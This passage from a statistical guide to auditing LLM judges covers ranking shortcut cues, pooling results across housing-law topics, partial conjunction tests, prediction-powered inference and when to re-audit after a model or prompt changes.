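### Ranking the cues that remain

A screen can still leave more cues than the budget allows. The auditor can rank them by the harm each would do in ordinary use,

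$$\text{priority} = f \times e \times c$$

where $f$ is the share of real comparisons in which the cue favours the worse answer, $e$ is the share of otherwise correct verdicts that the cue then makes wrong, and $c$ is the cost of one wrong verdict.

Suppose the company that grades answers to tenants' questions has three cues left to test and can collect at most 400 audit pairs. An invented detail, such as a made-up court ruling, could lead a tenant to miss a deadline, so the company counts each of those errors as ten ordinary ones. The last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect the win rate seen in screening, after correcting for three tests.

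| Cue | $f$ | $e$ | Errors per 10,000 comparisons | Cost of each | Total cost | Win rate in screening | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented details | 1% | 30% | 30 | 10 | 300 | 70% | 63 |
| List format | 10% | 15% | 150 | 1 | 150 | 60% | 259 |
| Formal tone | 20% | 5% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 55% | 1,044 |

Testing all three would take 1,366 pairs. Formal tone is the most common cue, but it has the lowest total cost and needs by far the most pairs, so the company should leave it out. If the company decides this before opening the audit set, it only has to correct for two tests. The other two cues then need 57 and 235 pairs, or 292 in total.

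The remaining 108 pairs are best used to test invented details. With 165 pairs instead of 57, the audit could detect a true win rate as low as about 62%, rather than 70%. Detecting smaller effects is useful because screening tends to exaggerate the effects of the cues it selects. The company should also report that it did not test formal tone, so that nobody mistakes the missing result for a pass.

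The ranking puts invented details first only if such an error does more than five times as much harm as an ordinary one, which is for the housing lawyers to judge. The ranking also depends on how often each cue occurs, which is hard to estimate for a rare cue. Five cases in a sample of 500 comparisons are compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%, which would put the total harm between about 100 and 700.

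### Combining results from several domains

An auditor should estimate a cue's effect in each domain before combining the results. Suppose the company tests the list format on four kinds of questions, with 200 pairs for each. The p-values test the claim that the judge prefers lists.

| Topic | Judge prefers list | p-value | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 64% | 0.00005 | 63% |
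| Repairs | 58% | 0.014 | 57% |
| Rent rises | 50% | 0.53 | 50% |
| Evictions | 40% | 0.998 | 41% |

The judge clearly favours lists on deposits and disfavours them on evictions, but the pooled average is 53% (95% confidence interval about 49.5% to 56.5%), which on its own could suggest that lists hardly matter. The pooled average is useful for measuring the judge's overall preference for lists, and for that purpose the auditor should weight each topic by how often tenants ask about it.

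Partial pooling keeps the topics separate but moves each estimate towards the average, and moves the noisier estimates further. For topic $k$ with observed rate $y_k$ and overall average $\bar{y}$, the new estimate is

$$w_k\, y_k + (1 - w_k)\,\bar{y}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_k^2}$$

where $s_k$ is the typical chance error in that topic and $\tau$ is how much the true rates vary between topics. In this example, $s_k$ is about 3.5 points and $\tau$ about 10, so each topic keeps about 89% of its distance from the average and the estimates hardly change. A fifth topic with only 20 pairs would have a chance error of about 11 points. If the judge preferred lists in 75% of those pairs, partial pooling would lower the estimate to about 63%. Four topics give only a rough idea of $\tau$, however, so the auditor should show the raw rates as well.

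*BayesJudge* (2026) combines three judges in a joint model that estimates a separate position bias for each. The estimates are −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative number means a preference for the answer shown second. Because all three are negative, a plain average of these judges would still favour the second answer. The paper argues that opposing biases cancel when the model combines the judges, but these judges' biases are not opposed, so any improvement would have to come from estimating each judge's bias and removing it.

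A partial conjunction test asks whether a cue has an effect in at least $u$ of $N$ domains. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, contrast this with an ordinary meta-analysis, which can reject the idea of no effect because of one very strong study. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend a simple version of the test. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and computes

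$$p^{u/N} = (N - u + 1)\,p_{(u)}$$

where $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$-th smallest. For two of the four topics, this gives 3 × 0.014, or about 0.043, which is below 5%. For three topics, the result is above 1. The auditor can therefore say that the judge prefers lists in at least two topics. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) uses the same kind of lower bound to measure how well a finding replicates.

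Wang and colleagues used this test for their three rewriting models. With $u = 2$ and $N = 3$, the formula doubles the middle p-value. They then multiplied the result by 17, the number of cues, and required the product to be below 1%, so the middle p-value had to be below about 0.0003.

Counting the significant domains is less reliable. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no effect in any of them, and at least one looked significant in 96% of runs. The formula above wrongly reported an effect in 0.1% of runs. A more sensitive version based on Fisher's method did so in 2% of runs when the datasets were independent, but in 23% when some were correlated. The simpler formula's error rate stayed just under 5% with correlated datasets. It is safer when several rewriting models edit the same answers, because their results will be correlated.

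Each p-value also has to test for a difference in one specified direction. Dror and colleagues applied their method to two programs that label words by part of speech in 23 languages. In six languages the difference was still significant after a strict correction, but in three of those (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian) the program that was supposed to be better had done worse. The p-values evidently tested for a difference in either direction. If the auditor made the same mistake with the four topics, the judge's lower scores for lists on the evictions topic would count as further evidence that it scores lists higher.

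An auditor who wants to test both directions can allow 2.5% for each. In this example, the results would then support a preference for lists in at least one topic and against them in at least one other.

### Adding a few expert labels to many machine labels

When expert labels are scarce, an auditor can combine a few of them with many from an LLM judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to do this called prediction-powered inference. The machine labels give a precise estimate that may be biased, and the human labels measure the bias:

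$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j\big)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the rate according to the machine on $n$ cases without human labels. On $m$ other cases, the machine gives a label $\hat{Y}_j$ and a person gives a label $Y_j$, each either 0 or 1.

Suppose the company wants to know how often housing lawyers prefer the formal version of an answer. A stronger judge model picks the formal version in 60% of 5,000 pairs. The lawyers label another 300 pairs. In 27 of them the judge picks the formal version and the lawyers pick the plain one, and in 9 the reverse happens. The judge overstates the preference by 18 pairs in 300, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 54%.

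If $d$ is the share of cases where the machine and the experts disagree, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - (p - \theta)^2}{m}$$

With $d$ at 12%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the lawyers' 300 labels alone. Without the machine labels, the company would need about 570 labels from the lawyers to get the 4.1-point margin.

The method helps much less with rare outcomes. Suppose the company wants to estimate the evaluator's error rate, which is actually 13%. If the stronger judge estimates 20% and disagrees with the lawyers on 11% of cases, the combined estimate is no more precise than one from the 300 labels alone.

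The correction works even if the stronger judge relies on the same shortcut cue as the evaluator, as long as the lawyers don't. But the pairs the lawyers label must be a random sample of the same kind of cases. If all 300 pairs concern deposits, the correction may be badly wrong for evictions.

### When broad and narrow results disagree

Once an auditor has tested a cue on both broad data and the audit set, there are four possible outcomes.

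| Broad data | Audit set | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The evaluator relies on the cue generally | Repair the evaluator if the cue is a shortcut, then test it on new pairs |
| Effect | No clear effect | The cue doesn't matter in this domain, or the audit set is too small | Check the confidence interval and collect more pairs if it includes an effect that matters |
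| No clear effect | Effect | The cue is local, or its effects cancel in the mixture | Split the broad data by topic, and repair the evaluator for this domain |
| No clear effect | No clear effect | Any average effect is probably small in both | Record the smallest effect the tests could have detected |

Even when both tests find an effect, the size of the problem depends on how often the cue occurs. For example, triple spaces almost never appear in real answers, so an auditor who only wants to rank chatbots can give that cue low priority.

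A cue that is statistically significant in the broad data but not in the audit set may still have the same effect in both. Suppose a judge prefers lists in 57% of 400 broad pairs and 54% of 200 audit pairs. Only the broad result is statistically significant, but the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the judge could easily have the same preference in both. The auditor should test the difference itself before concluding that the audit domain is safe.

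If an effect appears in the audit set but not in the broad data, the repair can still go ahead if the auditor named the cue in advance. A cue that someone noticed while reading the audit pairs still needs to be tested on new pairs.

An auditor who finds nothing in either set still can't rule out a small effect, or a larger one on some other kind of prompt.

### Carrying results over to another benchmark or judge

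In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict human preferences from the internal activations of 50 judges, and tested how well the probes carried over between benchmarks. On LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is worse, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 46% of the time, while one type of probe reached 76%. But when that probe was moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2, it was 29 points less accurate than the judges' verdicts. In a wider test on eight benchmarks, probes beat the verdicts on only one when the benchmark being tested was left out of their training data. Pooling training data from several benchmarks produced a gain of about 3 points on a new one.

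This is only indirect evidence about whether cues carry over, because a probe isn't a list of cues. One likely cause of the failure is that benchmarks differ in how strongly surface features correlate with the labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a classifier given only the answers' lengths predicted the human label 96% of the time on RewardBench 2 and 80% on LLMBar, but did no better than chance on three other benchmarks. An auditor can run the same check on any labelled dataset. If length predicts nearly every label, an evaluator's high accuracy is poor evidence that it judges content.

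Position bias carried over much better. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) that contribute most to it. Switching off the top-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. This may be because position is unrelated to what an answer contains, whereas the value of length or formality depends on the question, but one bias is too little evidence for a general rule.

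Results also differ between judges. Soumik used 50 pairs of answers with much the same content but different lengths. Most pairs consisted of a short answer and a padded version of it. The table shows the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one, under three prompting methods.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning and scoring criteria, run in both orders |
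|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers while Llama and the Gemini models prefer long ones. The judges clearly differ in how strongly they favour length, since the gap between Llama and Claude is too large for chance to explain easily. The evidence that Claude prefers concise answers is weaker. With 50 pairs, chance alone could typically move a score by up to 0.14, so Claude may have had no length preference. Its score also became positive under both of the other methods.

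These models are old, but the practical advice still holds. A result for one judge can suggest what to test on another, but it can't replace testing the second judge directly.

A repair may not carry over to other data either. In one test, Llama was asked to give its reasoning and score answers on set criteria, and it judged each pair in both orders. This raised its agreement with human labels from 65.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, but lowered it from 66.5% to 53.5% on LLMBar. The method declares a tie whenever the two orders give different winners. That can help on MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the sampled pairs a tie, but it counts as an error on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. An auditor who tested the repair only on MT-Bench would have missed the drop on LLMBar.

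### When a new version needs a new audit

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. With the method that hurt Llama on LLMBar, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points without any change to the model. An audit should therefore treat the model, its prompt and the rule for combining its verdicts together as the evaluator, and at least partly retest it when any of them changes.

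Providers sometimes change a model without the user noticing. Soumik accessed GPT-4o and the Gemini models through general names that can point to different versions over time. To catch such changes, an auditor can rerun a fixed set of pairs at intervals, as Sunkavalli did with essays, and compare the verdicts pair by pair. A judge that repeats 98% of its verdicts on unchanged prompts should change about 4 in 200. Ten or more changes in 200 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, which is a good reason to retest.

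*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends running at least two different models on the same outputs and watching for divergence. This works on live data without new human labels, but it won't reveal a bias that the models share.

The size of the new audit should depend on what changed. After a small update or a new prompt, the auditor can rerun the existing counterfactual pairs, which requires only new verdicts from the evaluator because the texts already exist. If the developer used those pairs to repair the evaluator, the auditor needs a sealed batch instead. A new underlying model also requires a new search for shortcut cues, since it may rely on cues that the old one did not use. When a company starts using an evaluator on a new kind of question, the auditor needs a new audit set even if the evaluator has not changed.
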